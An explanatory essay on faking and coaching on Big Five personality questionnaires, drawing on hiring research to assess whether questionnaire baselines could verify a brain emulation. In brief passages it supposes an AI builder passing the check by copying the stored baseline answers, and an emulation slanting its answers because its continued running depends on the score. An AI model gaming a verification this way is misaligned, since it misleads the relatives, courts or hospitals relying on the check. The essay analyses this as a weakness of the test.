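# Faking and coaching on personality questionnaires, and what they mean for checking brain emulations

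## Personality questionnaires as a baseline for checking a brain emulation

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements about habits and feelings, and the person filling it in marks how true each one is of them. Employers use these questionnaires to choose between applicants, and psychologists use them in research and in the clinic. Most people can see which answers look good. *Faking good* means deliberately giving answers that make one look better than honest answers would, and *coaching* means telling a test-taker how the scoring works or how to answer. Personnel psychologists, who study how organisations pick people, have measured how much both practices change scores and how well anyone can detect them.

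The same weakness would matter for checking an *emulation*, a computer model of a particular person's brain that would think and act as that person would. Some researchers hope that computers will one day run emulations. If an AI system (the *builder*) made one, somebody would have to check whether it resembled the person. One easy way is to give the emulation a personality questionnaire and compare its answers with a *baseline*, the answers the person recorded before anyone created the emulation. No human emulation exists, so any claim about testing one is an inference from research on people and, lately, on AI models.

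### How answers become scores

Much research on personality uses the *Big Five* traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, whose opposite is emotional stability. In *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, Soto and John describe a widely used questionnaire with 60 items, twelve for each trait. They call openness "open-mindedness" and neuroticism "negative emotionality". According to UC San Diego, the answers run from 1 for "disagree strongly" to 5 for "agree strongly", with 3 as neutral.

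Six of the conscientiousness items describe a conscientious person, for example "Is dependable, steady". The other six describe the opposite, for example "Tends to be lazy". The scorer subtracts each answer to these reversed items from 6, so a 2 on laziness counts as a 4 on conscientiousness. The trait score is the average of the twelve resulting numbers. If someone's answers add up to 22 on the favourable items and 16 on the unfavourable ones, reversing turns the 16 into 36 − 16 = 20. The total is then 42, and the trait score is 42 / 12 = 3.5.

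Soto and John balanced the items this way because some people agree with almost anything. A person who answers 4 to all twelve gets six 4s and six 2s, which average to 3, the middle of the scale. But balancing does not prevent faking. Someone who wants to look conscientious can score a perfect 5 by agreeing strongly with the flattering half of the statements and disagreeing strongly with the rest. Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* provides the form and scoring key to anyone who wants them.

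A score of 3.5 is hard to interpret without knowing how other people score. The *standard deviation*, or SD, measures how widely scores spread. Among 459 students, Soto and John found an average conscientiousness of 3.44 and an SD of 0.64. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of those students lie between 2.8 and 4.1. To compare two averages, psychologists divide the difference by the SD and call the result *d*. The women averaged 3.54 and the men 3.34, a difference of 0.20, which gives a d of 0.31.

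Suppose a person's honest conscientiousness score is 3.5 on a scale with an SD of 0.6 (both figures are illustrative). The score is the average of twelve answers, so raising it by half an SD, or 0.3 points, takes 3.6 steps in total. The person could therefore gain slightly more than half an SD by moving four answers one step each, say from "agree a little" to "agree strongly". This takes very little dishonesty, and arguably none, because a person in a confident mood might shift four answers without noticing.

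*Reliability* is how consistently a scale gives the same person the same score, measured from 0 to 1. One common estimate, alpha, comes from a single sitting and reflects how closely answers to the different items correlate. For conscientiousness, Soto and John report an alpha of .88 in an internet sample and .86 among students. They also had 110 students answer twice, eight weeks apart, and found a retest reliability of .83. The retest figure is the right one for checking an emulation, because the check also compares two sittings.

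A person's *profile* is their set of scores across all the scales, and an emulation achieves a *match* when its profile agrees with the baseline within a tolerance set in advance. With an SD of 0.6 and a reliability of .83, the standard formula gives the differences between two honest sittings an SD of 0.6 × √(2 × 0.17), or about 0.35 points. A tolerance of 0.3 points would therefore reject the real person, answering honestly two months later, about two times in five on just one of the five traits. A tolerance wide enough to accept the original would also accept many other people who score near 3.5.

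*Validity* is how far a score measures what its makers intend, and researchers often judge it by what the score predicts. Soto and John asked people who knew 184 of the students, mostly friends and romantic partners, to rate them on the same items. Self-ratings and peer ratings correlated at .53 for conscientiousness, and the correlations for the five traits ranged from .42 for openness to .69 for extraversion. Students low in conscientiousness also reported more self-indulgence over the previous six months, and peers described students low in neuroticism as better at handling stress. But five scores leave out much about a person. In the same study, the five scores from the questionnaire's predecessor accounted on average for about a quarter of the variation in twenty outcomes of this sort. The students also answered for research or course credit, so the same figures may not hold when people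 answer with a job at stake.

### What an emulation would be, and how far off it is

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A simulation reproduces a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation does so by running the same internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would recall the event or report that it could not. An emulation is not necessarily accurate, and they treat faithfulness, meaning how closely the model's predictions fit the living original, as a separate quantity to measure.

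The diary model fails because a diary holds far too little information to determine its writer's brain, and a questionnaire holds much less. Sixty answers with five options each hold at most 139 bits, about what it takes to store seventeen typed characters.

Researchers have complete synapse-level wiring diagrams only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), a company called Eon Systems has used a model of the fly's brain to drive a simulated body, though the model cannot form memories. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The largest human piece is about the same size, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people had fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. Supercomputers have run networks of 86 billion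 simplified neurons, about as many as a human brain has, but the modellers estimated the wiring from brain scans instead of tracing it, and the simulations ran at least 65 times slower than real time.

Larger projects are under way, but they are further from brain emulation than they sound. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Because the model would represent human brains in general, and would learn from scans that cannot pick out single neurons, it would not be an emulation of any of those people.

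Researchers currently evaluate brain models in two ways. They hold back some of the recorded neural activity and test how well the model predicts it, or they connect the model to a simulated or robotic body and compare its movements with the animal's. Zanichelli and colleagues complain that the field has no standard criteria for either. They also warn that quite different settings of neurons and synapses can produce similar output, so a good fit does not show that the model has the right mechanism, and that behavioural checks alone are not enough to evaluate a model of a human brain. They expressly leave aside whether an emulation would preserve someone's personality.

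### Why anyone would fall back on a questionnaire

Despite that warning, there is a case for using a behavioural test, even one with only 60 items, because the better checks look hard to carry out on a human emulation. Testing whether an emulation predicts held-back neural activity requires recordings of that activity, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording the whole human brain, cell by cell, will probably never be possible. Inspecting the wiring is hard because there are so many neurons. Experts needed more than 3.5 hours per neuron to correct the errors that software had left in the human sample. At that pace, 86 billion neurons would take some 150 million working years. Better software will cut the figure enormously, but then another AI system does the inspecting, and the people relying on it have to decide whether to trust it.

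The original person may not be available to question, because present methods of mapping a brain synapse by synapse start with a dead brain, which researchers fix chemically and cut into slices tens of nanometres thick. Relatives, a court or a hospital could then compare the emulation's behaviour only with what the person left behind, such as letters, recordings, friends' memories and perhaps a baseline questionnaire. A questionnaire is attractive here because it takes minutes, produces numerical scores, and has published figures for how much an ordinary person's score varies from one sitting to the next. There are no comparable figures for how much a person's letters should resemble each other.

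### Two earlier proposals

The idea of storing a person's questionnaire answers for this purpose is at least twenty years old. Bainbridge (2006), a sociologist, built software to record a personality through questionnaires. For one module, The Year 2100, he drew 2,000 predictions about the future from about 20,000 people's replies to an online survey. The user rates each prediction for how good it would be and how likely it is. Ten further modules, on beliefs, food, emotions and other subjects, brought the collection to 22,000 items and 44,000 ratings. Two of the modules consist of self-descriptions, which the user rates for how well they fit and how good it is to be that way. The second rating could be useful to anyone worried about faking, because it records which answers the person considers flattering.

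Bainbridge wrote that a person who rates themselves on the Big Five is arguably reporting a self-image, and that people who know them well might give a more objective picture. He also thought the Big Five insufficient to capture the core of an individual, which would require central attitudes, beliefs and skills as well. He still favored questionnaires because they were well developed and very cheap. He proposed working in a cycle of capturing some aspect of personality, emulating it, evaluating the emulation, and using the result to refine the capture. Bainbridge argued that this builds verification into the process. However, the evaluation serves to improve the record, and the principle sets no pass mark at which an emulation would count as the person.

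Martine Rothblatt, of the Terasem Movement, did set one. In an experiment she proposed in 2007, people deposit "mindfiles", digital records of their thoughts and feelings, and software called "mindware" adjusts itself until it mimics the depositor. One website for collecting mindfiles carried more than 100,000 of Bainbridge's questions. The test consists mainly of interviews. Two psychologists each spend 25 hours over a year with the living person, and two others do the same with the software. The teams then compare notes, and if they agree with a probability above 80% that the person and the software have the same consciousness, the software counts as a continuation of the person. Rothblatt would also use questionnaires on self-consciousness as a quantitative measure.

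The 80% comes from those questionnaires, whose published reliabilities were .79 and .84. Rothblatt mistakenly read these as roughly a .8 probability that the same person will produce the same score twice. A reliability of .8 is a correlation across many people. It isn't the chance that one person repeats a score, or a threshold for deciding that two minds are the same. The interviews seem to be the sounder half of the design, because fifty hours of conversation can reach topics that no stored file covers, such as the childhood memory in the diary example.

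Both proposals fit software to what a person reports or does rather than copying the brain, so both would yield a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' terms. Rothblatt's scheme also gives the mindware the stored answers by design. If the test later drew on those same answers, the mindware could pass by reproducing them.

A builder working from a scanned brain could do the same if it had access to the baseline. The person and the emulation could also distort the comparison. The person may fake good when recording the baseline, perhaps from vanity, because an employer or family member will see the result, or in the hope of waking up better organised. The emulation may know that its recognition or continued running depends on the score, and if it is faithful to someone who would slant their answers under that kind of pressure, it will slant its own too.

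## How far people shift their scores when something is at stake

Nobody has measured how much people flatter themselves on a questionnaire meant for checking an emulation. The closest evidence comes from hiring and university admissions, where people also know that someone will judge them by their answers. Psychologists have told volunteers to fake, compared job applicants with people who have nothing to gain, and tested the same people twice, once with a job or university place at stake and once without. These methods give different figures, so anyone estimating the distortion in a particular baseline has to decide which method best matches the conditions under which the person answered.

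### Telling volunteers to fake

In an instructed-faking study, researchers ask volunteers to answer honestly, then ask them or a second group to make the best possible impression. Only the instruction changes, so any difference in scores beyond chance must come from it. Viswesvaran and Ones (1999) pooled the results of many such experiments in a meta-analysis. Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, give its average differences as d = 0.50 when separate groups received the two instructions and 0.70 when the same people answered under both.

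People can distort their scores on personality questionnaires, and few findings in the field are as secure. Michael Campion, a former editor of the journal *Personnel Psychology*, counted 39 studies of the question up to 2002, and virtually all of them found that people can. His count appears in *Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts* (2007), by Morgeson, Campion and colleagues, which grew out of a panel discussion among five former editors of the field's two main journals.

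But volunteers who fake on request risk nothing. No employer will later interview them and notice that they don't match their answers, and they needn't feel dishonest, because the researcher asked them to fake. So these experiments measure how far people can shift their scores without coaching, rather than how far they choose to when faking is their own decision. Campion concluded from the same review that real applicants do not fake as much as they could.

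### Comparing applicants with other people

*A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) combined 33 studies that compared job applicants' scores with those of non-applicants. The applicants scored higher by 0.45 SD on conscientiousness and 0.44 on emotional stability, but only by 0.13 on openness and 0.11 on extraversion. The order of the traits changed substantially for some jobs, including sales, and Birkeland and colleagues infer that applicants distort their scores on whichever traits the job seems to call for. They also found much larger differences on questionnaires that measure the Big Five directly than on those that measure them indirectly. The BFI-2 is a direct measure, so applicants may shift their scores on it by more than the pooled averages.

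This design compares different people, and applicants may really be more conscientious than settled employees. *The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions* (Rosse, Stecher and colleagues, 1998) reports a comparison where that explanation is less plausible. The study tested 197 applicants and 73 employees of a property management firm at a Colorado ski resort, mostly housekeepers, laundry attendants, maintenance workers and front desk clerks. The employees knew that their managers would not see individual answers. On average the applicants' scores were 0.65 SD more favourable. They scored higher on every desirable characteristic except excitement-seeking, which an employer might read as a taste for risk. The firm had hired similar people from the same labour market for years, so a real personality difference this large seems unlikely.

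Employees may also polish their answers, out of habit or because they don't fully trust the promise of confidentiality. If so, the comparison understates how far applicants depart from the truth. The size of the difference also depends heavily on which studies are included. Birkeland and colleagues' difference averages 0.30 across traits. Martínez and Salgado cite two other meta-analyses of the same kind of comparison that found 0.53 and 0.70, the second of which equals the figure for people who fake on request.

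### Testing the same people twice

The best way to measure how far people shift their scores is to compare each person's answers as an applicant with the same person's answers when nothing was at stake. Hu and Connelly (2021), in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, pooled 20 studies that did this. People scored moderately higher as applicants, and scores varied slightly less between people. ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* gives the average rise as 0.59 SD for conscientiousness and 0.44 SD for extraversion.

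The rise was larger when people answered as applicants first and under low stakes afterwards than in the opposite order. This may be because people who have already answered frankly remember some of their answers and hesitate to contradict them.

Scores can shift much more on some traits than on others. In *Testing personality in student selection*, Weissenbacher, Jud and Krammer (2025) followed 448 applicants for teacher training in Austria. When they registered for the admission exam, the applicants filled in a voluntary questionnaire that could not affect their result. They then answered the same items again in the exam itself. On a scale from 1 to 5, average emotional stability rose from 3.48 to 3.97, while conscientiousness rose only from 4.30 to 4.44 and agreeableness from 4.07 to 4.18.

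Weissenbacher and colleagues suggest that applicants think employers especially value emotional stability. Scores on that trait also had the most room to rise. The applicants had already rated themselves as very conscientious when nothing was at stake, and some were probably trying to make a good impression even then, since they were in the middle of registering for an exam.

The reported d of 0.92 for emotional stability is the average change divided by the SD of the *changes*. Dividing by the SD of the scores themselves, as researchers do when they compare separate groups, gives about 0.77. The choice of SD can therefore explain part of the disagreement between designs, and converting a published d into points on a questionnaire requires knowing which SD was used.

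### Why the figures disagree

The two meta-analyses of real applicants found fairly similar shifts in conscientiousness (0.45 and 0.59) but very different shifts in extraversion (0.11 and 0.44). The mix of jobs could explain much of this. An applicant for a sales job has reason to look outgoing, while someone who wants to be an archivist may prefer to seem quiet. These shifts partly cancel when researchers average them, so an average near zero can hide a lot of faking in both directions. Almost all employers value conscientiousness and emotional stability, so applicants of all kinds shift their scores on these traits in the same direction.

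Scores shift more in instructed-faking experiments than among real applicants because everyone in the experiment fakes, while some applicants exaggerate a lot, some exaggerate a little and some tell the truth. Volunteers who are asked to answer once honestly and once faking may also notice that the researcher expects a difference, and produce one.

One large study seems to contradict all of this. In *Personality measurement, faking, and employment selection*, Hogan, Barrett and Hogan (2007) compared the scores of 5,266 people who were rejected for a job and applied for it again six months later, filling in the same Big Five questionnaire both times. No more than 5.2% of them improved on any scale, though one would expect rejected applicants to try for a better score. Scores were as likely to fall as to rise, and only three people changed on all five scales by more than measurement error would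 explain. Hogan and colleagues concluded that faking is not a significant problem in real hiring.

The result is not in much doubt, but these applicants wanted the job on both occasions. Someone who exaggerates both times gets about the same score twice, as does someone who is honest both times, and they can't be told apart without a sitting at which nothing is at stake. The study does show that rejection makes few people fake harder than they did before.

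Griffith, Chmielowski and Yoshita (2007), in *Do applicants fake?*, made the missing comparison by asking people who had applied for a job to complete the same questionnaire again, this time honestly. Between 30% and 50% had scored higher as applicants, depending on how large a difference the researchers required. The two studies are compatible if many applicants fake and do so consistently.

Hogan Assessments' *How Faking Impacts Personality Assessment Results* nevertheless cites the retest study as evidence that people either can't or don't fake. The data came from Hogan's own questionnaire, so the company has an interest in the answer. The claim that people can't fake is also very hard to reconcile with the experiments in which people were told to fake.

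The retest study suggests that a baseline for checking an emulation may be too flattering even if it agrees closely with an older questionnaire in the person's files. This can happen when the person had something to gain on both occasions. An emulation that repeated the exaggeration might then match the baseline, while an equally faithful one that answered frankly would not.

### What a typical shift does to one score

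On the same twelve-item conscientiousness scale, with an SD of 0.6, a rise of 0.59 SD is about 0.35 points. That would lift an average honest score of, say, 3.5 to about 3.85, the equivalent of moving roughly four of the twelve answers up by one step each. If honest scores follow a bell curve, the same rise would take a person from the 50th percentile of honest respondents to about the 72nd, or from the 84th to about the 94th.

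The difference between two honest sittings also has an SD of about 0.35 points, so nobody could confidently detect the distortion by comparing one person's two scores. Unlike ordinary variation, the distortion nearly always goes in the same direction.

With a tolerance of 0.3 points, a baseline that is 0.35 points too high raises the real person's failure rate on an honest retest of conscientiousness from about two in five to about three in five. Assuming an emulation's scores would vary between sittings as a person's do, an accurate and honest emulation would fail just as often, while one wrongly built to be 0.35 points more conscientious than the person would fail only about two times in five. A tester who trusted the baseline would therefore prefer the worse emulation.

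### How many applicants fake

An average rise in scores is a poor guide to how many people faked. *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* (Seitz and Ulitzsch, 2026) cites a literature review's estimate that roughly 30% of applicants fake, give or take ten percentage points. *The Impact of Applicant Faking on Selection Measures* compared real applicants' answers with the same people's later ones and found that about half had faked on at least one of the characteristics it measured.

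Seitz and Ulitzsch also looked at single answers, using data from 1,824 applicants for police traineeships in Germany who answered 31 items on emotional stability, extraversion and conscientiousness. They used a statistical model to estimate how the applicants had arrived at their answers. About half of all answers reflected only the person's actual traits, a quarter mixed those traits with an attempt to look good, and a quarter reflected only the attempt to look good. The model classed 614 people, about a third, as honest on every item, and just 17 as purely faking on every item. About 66% of the answers to one item were honest, compared with 29% on another. Seitz and Ulitzsch warn that the model often misclassifies single answers, so the overall proportions are more reliable than the classification of any one answer.

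Estimates of 30%, 50% and two-thirds may all be right, because the researchers count different things. Suppose a researcher counts someone as a faker only if their score rises beyond the range that ordinary variation stays within 95% of the time. With the figures used above, the rise must exceed 1.96 × 0.35, or about 0.69 points, which takes more than eight steps. Someone who moved four answers by one step each would usually not be counted. A researcher who examines every answer could count the same person as having faked a third of the questionnaire.

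The averages also make more sense if small exaggerations are common. If only 30% of applicants raised their conscientiousness scores and the rest did not change theirs, an average rise of 0.59 SD would require each faker to gain almost two SDs. On the scale above, that means going from 3.5 to 4.7, close to a perfect score. Some applicants surely do this, but it seems more likely that much of the average rise comes from people who improve a few answers and wouldn't consider it faking.

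Subtracting a person's exaggeration from their score would require predicting how much they exaggerate. Weissenbacher and colleagues tried to explain the size of the shift among their teacher-training applicants from age, gender, intelligence, personality, how much the applicants wanted the place, and how relevant they thought each trait was. Together, these factors explained less than 7% of the variation between people for emotional stability, where the prediction worked best, and 4% for agreeableness. More conscientious applicants raised their emotional stability scores slightly more, although the researchers had expected them to fake less.

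This rules out correcting for exaggeration by taking 0.35 points off every baseline. That would give the right average, but it would make honest people look less conscientious than they are and remove little of the inflation from the worst exaggerators' scores.

### Who ends up at the top of the list

Rosse and colleagues point out that inflated scores do damage because some people distort more than others. If all applicants inflated their scores equally, their order would stay the same and an employer could ignore the problem. The researchers ranked the 162 ski-resort applicants with complete data by conscientiousness, then looked at who would get a job if the firm hired from the top. They measured distortion with an impression management scale, a set of items that people tend to answer differently when they are trying to look good. They called a score on this scale extreme if it was at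 least three SDs above the employees' average.

Of all the applicants, 13% had extreme scores, including seven of the top eight (the best 5%), nine of the top 16, and 19 of the top 81 (half the pool). Such scales are open to doubt because some people honestly behave as well as they claim. Even among the employees, who had little reason to pretend, the more dutiful and deliberate people scored higher on this one, so the seven may not all have been fakers. But the concentration of extreme scores at the very top is what one would expect if faking helps people get there.

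A simple calculation gives a similar result. Suppose that 30% of applicants raise their scores by one SD, that the rest are honest, and that the two groups have the same honest scores on average. The fakers then make up about 77% of the top twentieth of the list but only 46% of the top half, so the problem is worse for more selective employers. Watrin, Weihrauch and Wilhelm (2022), in *The criterion-related validity of conscientiousness in personnel selection*, describe the extreme case, in which just three applicants in a hundred fake their way to the top and fill the only three vacancies, so every new employee has an invalid score.

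Faking can weaken an emulation check even though the check does not rank anybody. A profile helps to identify a person only to the extent that other people's profiles differ from it, and profiles become more alike when applicants push their answers towards the same ideal. Among the Austrian applicants, the SD of emotional stability fell from 0.67 to 0.60 once the exam was at stake, and the SD of conscientiousness fell from 0.52 to 0.46. If an emulation matched a baseline recorded under such conditions, the match would be weaker evidence that it resembled one particular person, because it would also resemble many other people who were trying to look like good employees.

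### Whether distorted scores still predict behaviour

Employers care less about whether a score is true than about whether it predicts how well someone will work. Psychologists measure this by correlating test scores with job performance, usually a supervisor's rating, measured at the same time or later. A correlation of 0 means the score is no help, and 1 means it predicts perfectly. Psychologists have argued for about thirty years over how much faking lowers this correlation, and for much of that time those who thought the effect was small were winning the argument.

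Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that other people approve of. Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss (1996) called it a red herring. In their meta-analysis, scores on scales meant to measure this tendency were unrelated to job performance (a correlation of .01) and to counterproductive behaviour such as rule-breaking (−.03). Adjusting Big Five scores for the tendency did not make them better predictors of performance. On this argument, employers have no reason to worry about distortion if it does not harm prediction.

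Rosse and colleagues had two main objections to that meta-analysis. Most of its scales mixed deliberate faking with sincere overconfidence, which may be a real part of someone's personality. Also, a correlation across all applicants hardly changes when a few people jump to the top of the list, even though those few are the ones who get hired.

Morgeson and colleagues criticized personality testing in selection because the tests predicted job performance so poorly. They thought faking was unavoidable and "perhaps" not the issue. Campion counted eight studies finding that faking affected prediction and ten finding that it did not. Robert Dipboye, another of the former editors, noted that to fake an answer people must understand the question, know the truth about themselves and deliberately depart from it. He suspected that outright lies explain less of the tests' weakness than poor self-knowledge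 and confusion over what the items mean.

Another defect of the early evidence is that most of it did not come from applicants. Watrin and colleagues gathered 102 samples that related conscientiousness to supervisors' ratings. The correlation was .18 among existing employees and .14 among applicants, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But only ten of the samples consisted of applicants, and only about 12% of the studies matched employers' situation by testing real applicants and measuring their performance later. Watrin and colleagues therefore considered the question open.

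Two newer meta-analyses mostly settle the question. *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings* (Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, 2025) compared studies done with little at stake, such as assessments of current employees, with studies of applicants. The correlation between scores and job performance was .17 at low stakes and .13 at high stakes in unmatched studies, and .27 and .12 in matched studies. The matched figures deserve more weight because unmatched studies can differ in their jobs, their questionnaires and many other ways besides the stakes. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that is associated with the score. In the matched studies, that share falls from about 7% at low stakes to between 1% and 2% at high stakes.

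Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, found a smaller loss of predictive power in 80 pairs of samples. One sample in each pair had answered honestly, and the other either was applying for a job or had been told to fake. Depending on the trait, the motivated samples kept between 64% and 72% of the predictive power, compared with 44% for applicants in Loy and colleagues' matched studies. The loss appeared among real applicants as well as people told to fake. Speer and colleagues still consider the tests useful, and *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, a recent critical review, also concludes that prediction weakens but does not disappear. The view that faking is a red herring no longer looks tenable in its strong form. The size of the loss is uncertain, but a third to a half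 seems a fair reading.

### Why prediction does not vouch for one person's answers

Applicants' scores keep half to two-thirds of their ability to predict behavior, but this doesn't show that a baseline from a job application is accurate enough to check an emulation against. A correlation stays the same if every applicant's score rises by the same amount, so it can't show how far each score is from the person's honest one.

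If faking is unrelated to applicants' honest scores and later performance, the 30% who raise their scores by one SD increase the variance of the scores (the square of the SD) from 1 to 1 + (0.3 × 0.7) = 1.21. The SD rises to 1.1, and the correlation with performance shrinks by the same factor, so a correlation of .27 becomes .25. Few employers would notice that drop, but three in ten applicants now have a score that is wrong by a full SD, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to the 84th percentile.

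If all the applicants had raised their scores by one SD, every score would have been wrong, but the correlation would not have changed, because a correlation depends on people's positions relative to each other. Checking an emulation means comparing its actual scores with the recorded ones, so a shift that makes no difference to an employer can determine whether the emulation matches.

The scores spread out in the calculation, but real applicants' scores usually bunch together, presumably because people with low honest scores have more to gain and more room to rise. This bunching removes some of the true differences between people, and may be one reason the losses Loy and colleagues found are so much larger than .02.

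Faked scores can also predict performance for the wrong reason. Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues (2018), in *The “g” in Faking*, suggest that applicants need cognitive ability to work out which profile an employer would like best and to produce it. Cognitive ability also helps people do their jobs, so an untidy but clever applicant could get a high conscientiousness score and go on to perform well, even though the score misdescribed them. The Austrian data give this some support, because the more intelligent applicants raised their conscientiousness and emotional stability scores a little more than others did. But *The Impact of Applicant Faking on Selection Measures* reports that fakers performed worse than non-fakers, which counts against it. In either case, an emulation built to match the faked score would be more orderly than the original person.

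A tester who has only a single score from a job application can still roughly estimate how likely it is to be inflated. Assume again that 30% of applicants add one SD and the others add nothing. Bayes' rule combines that 30% with how common the recorded score would be in each group. For a score at the honest average, 3.5 on the scale used above, the probability that the person faked is about 21%. It rises to 41% at 4.1 and to 66% at 4.7. An average score is decent evidence of honesty, and the most flattering baselines deserve the most suspicion. These figures would change if more people faked or if they faked more skilfully, and both are possible when applicants know how the scoring works.

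## What coaching and outside help add

Someone who fakes without help has to guess how the questionnaire turns answers into scores, what kind of person the employer wants, and whether some items are there to catch liars. Coaching can supply any of this information. People who know how the scoring works can raise their scores further. If they know which profile the employer wants, they can aim for that instead of the most flattering one. Knowing how testers look for faking helps them avoid suspicion. In many experiments, researchers taught participants more than one of these things at once, which makes the results harder to compare.

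### Knowing how the scoring works

The scoring is simpler than many applicants suppose. *What if applicants knew how personality tests are scored?* (König and Jansen, 2017) describes earlier interviews in which some applicants thought employers might prefer answers in the middle of the scale, because strong ones could look stubborn. Others thought the test measured consistency, so once they had answered one item honestly, they had a reason to answer similar items honestly too. These beliefs are usually wrong, and they lead applicants to fake less.

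König and Jansen tested whether people answer differently when they know how a questionnaire is scored. They recruited 187 Swiss management assistants who were taking a course about job selection. All read an advertisement from an invented company that wanted someone open to new challenges, conscientious, outgoing, easy to get along with and even-tempered. They also read that the best answer to an item about a desirable trait is "strongly agree". Then 93 learned that testers simply average the answers for each trait, after reversing some items, while the other 94 read about online testing. Everyone filled in a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as an applicant, with 50 Swiss francs for the best 5%, and again half an hour later, this time honestly.

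The informed group averaged 4.53 on conscientiousness and the others 4.33, a difference of between two and three scale points in total over the trait's twelve items. That is a d of 0.51, or 0.48 after adjusting for honest scores. The adjusted gains for extraversion and agreeableness were about 0.3, and those for emotional stability and openness could be due to chance. König and Jansen changed only two paragraphs of the instructions, yet the effect on conscientiousness was about as large as in studies that used a training session, a coaching video or an advice book. At least for that trait, people may get most of the benefit of coaching from about a minute of reading.

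Even the informed participants could have faked much more. Twelve of them got a perfect score for conscientiousness, compared with two of the others, and nobody in either group got one for extraversion, openness or agreeableness. Some may not have recognised the favourable answer on some items. Others may have thought it wrong to fake more, or not cared enough about 50 francs.

A 2010 experiment found larger effects. The researchers put 192 people in a situation that encouraged faking, coached some of them, and gave some a time limit. The time limit made no detectable difference. Coaching raised scores by an average of 0.76 SD: 0.97 for extraversion, 0.91 for openness, 0.75 for agreeableness, 0.67 for emotional stability and 0.48 for conscientiousness.

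Conscientiousness gained least from coaching here but most in the Swiss study. One explanation is that people know without a coach that employers like conscientious staff. Real applicants already raise that score by about half an SD. They raise extraversion and openness much less consistently, so a coach can make a big difference by telling them which way to shift their answers on those traits. The Swiss participants had already learned which way to shift their answers by reading the advertisement, so they only had to learn how the scoring worked.

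Both experiments compared coached fakers with uncoached ones, so these gains come on top of ordinary faking. On the conscientiousness scale used earlier, coaching would add about 0.3 points to the 0.35 from ordinary faking, raising an honest score of 3.5 to about 4.15. This estimate is rough because it combines results from volunteers with results from real applicants. If the inflated score were used as the baseline, with a tolerance of 0.3 points, the real person answering honestly later would fail to match it about five times in six.

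Coaching also spreads outside the laboratory. *Retesting After Initial Failure, Coaching Rumors, and Warnings Against Faking* (Landers, Sackett and Tuzinski, 2011) found that faking became more common among real applicants as a rumour spread about how to answer an online personality test. According to NeoAcademic's *Combatting Lying on Personality Tests with Interactive Warnings* (2012), the organisation eventually added a warning that popped up when someone's first page showed a suspicious pattern of extreme answers, and the pattern became less common by the end of the test. Researchers can't control who hears a rumour, so the rise in faking could have had other causes. But these applicants had something to gain and no experimenter had asked them to fake, so the finding complements the experiments.

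### Why some tests are easier to coach than others

Employers use integrity tests to predict theft and rule-breaking. An overt test asks directly about such behavior, for instance whether the applicant has ever stolen from an employer. A covert test asks about personality and infers honesty from the answers, so its purpose is harder to see.

Alliger, Lilienfeld and Mitchell (1996), in *The Susceptibility of Overt and Covert Integrity Tests to Coaching and Faking*, divided volunteers into five groups and gave everyone both an overt and a covert test. One group simply took the tests, another tried to fake good, and the other three received coaching for the overt test, the covert test or both. The coaching included simple rules for answering and advice on avoiding high scores on the scales that flag suspicious answers. Coaching raised scores on the overt test much more than faking alone did,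 but neither seemed to work on the covert test.

A simple rule such as "deny any dishonesty" covers most of an overt test. It helps much less with a covert item, such as one about enjoying parties, because the test-taker has to know how a yes is scored. A coach may have to go through a covert test item by item.

A follow-up experiment in 2002, which also used both kinds of test, found that coached people had no real advantage in their scores over people who faked without coaching. This seems to contradict the earlier result for overt tests. Perhaps the uncoached fakers were already close to the best possible score. Or people who had learned to avoid looking suspicious may have held back on some items and lost part of what they gained on others.

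The Big Five experiments are probably the better guide for a baseline recorded on the BFI-2. Its items describe each trait almost by name, the favourable answer is usually obvious, and anyone can download the scoring key. In these respects it resembles an overt integrity test, so coaching is likely to work.

### Knowing how testers look for faking

Some questionnaires include items about unlikely virtues, such as never having told a lie. Few people can honestly claim these, so someone who claims many of them is probably trying to look good. In the 2002 experiment, the coached people still made a good impression on the integrity tests, though they scored no better than the other fakers. They largely avoided claiming unlikely virtues, so coaching made their faking harder to detect.

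In the 2010 experiment, too, coached participants scored 0.76 SD higher on the Big Five but only 0.06 SD higher on an impression management scale, a difference well within chance. The scale barely detected the extra distortion, so a tester who used it to estimate how much someone had exaggerated would have been badly wrong. This doesn't necessarily mean that coached participants looked honest, because the people they were compared with were faking too.

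Coaching weakens some checks more than others. The MMPI-2 is a long clinical questionnaire with several scales for catching people who invent or exaggerate symptoms. Palo Alto University's *You Can’t Pull a Fast One on the MMPI-2* summarises a meta-analysis of what happens when such people learn how the detection works. The F scale was better before coaching, but it lost about 40% of its ability to separate them from genuine patients, while the Fp scale lost about 10%. After coaching, the two scales performed about equally well, with differences of 1.19 and 1.29 SDs, which are still large. These figures don't carry over to faking good, because these people were trying to look ill and the scales that catch them are not the ones used on applicants. They do suggest comparing checks by how well they work on coached people.

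### Aiming at a particular profile

Employers sometimes want answers other than the most flattering ones. *You Are Rejected!* (Fu and Shi, 2025) reproduces a questionnaire for software engineers along with a company's reference answers, on a scale from 1 to 9. The company wanted a 9 for punctuality and keeping promises, but only a 3 for longing for success, being in control of one's own future and liking abstract thinking. An applicant who tried to look excellent in every way would be far from the reference answers.

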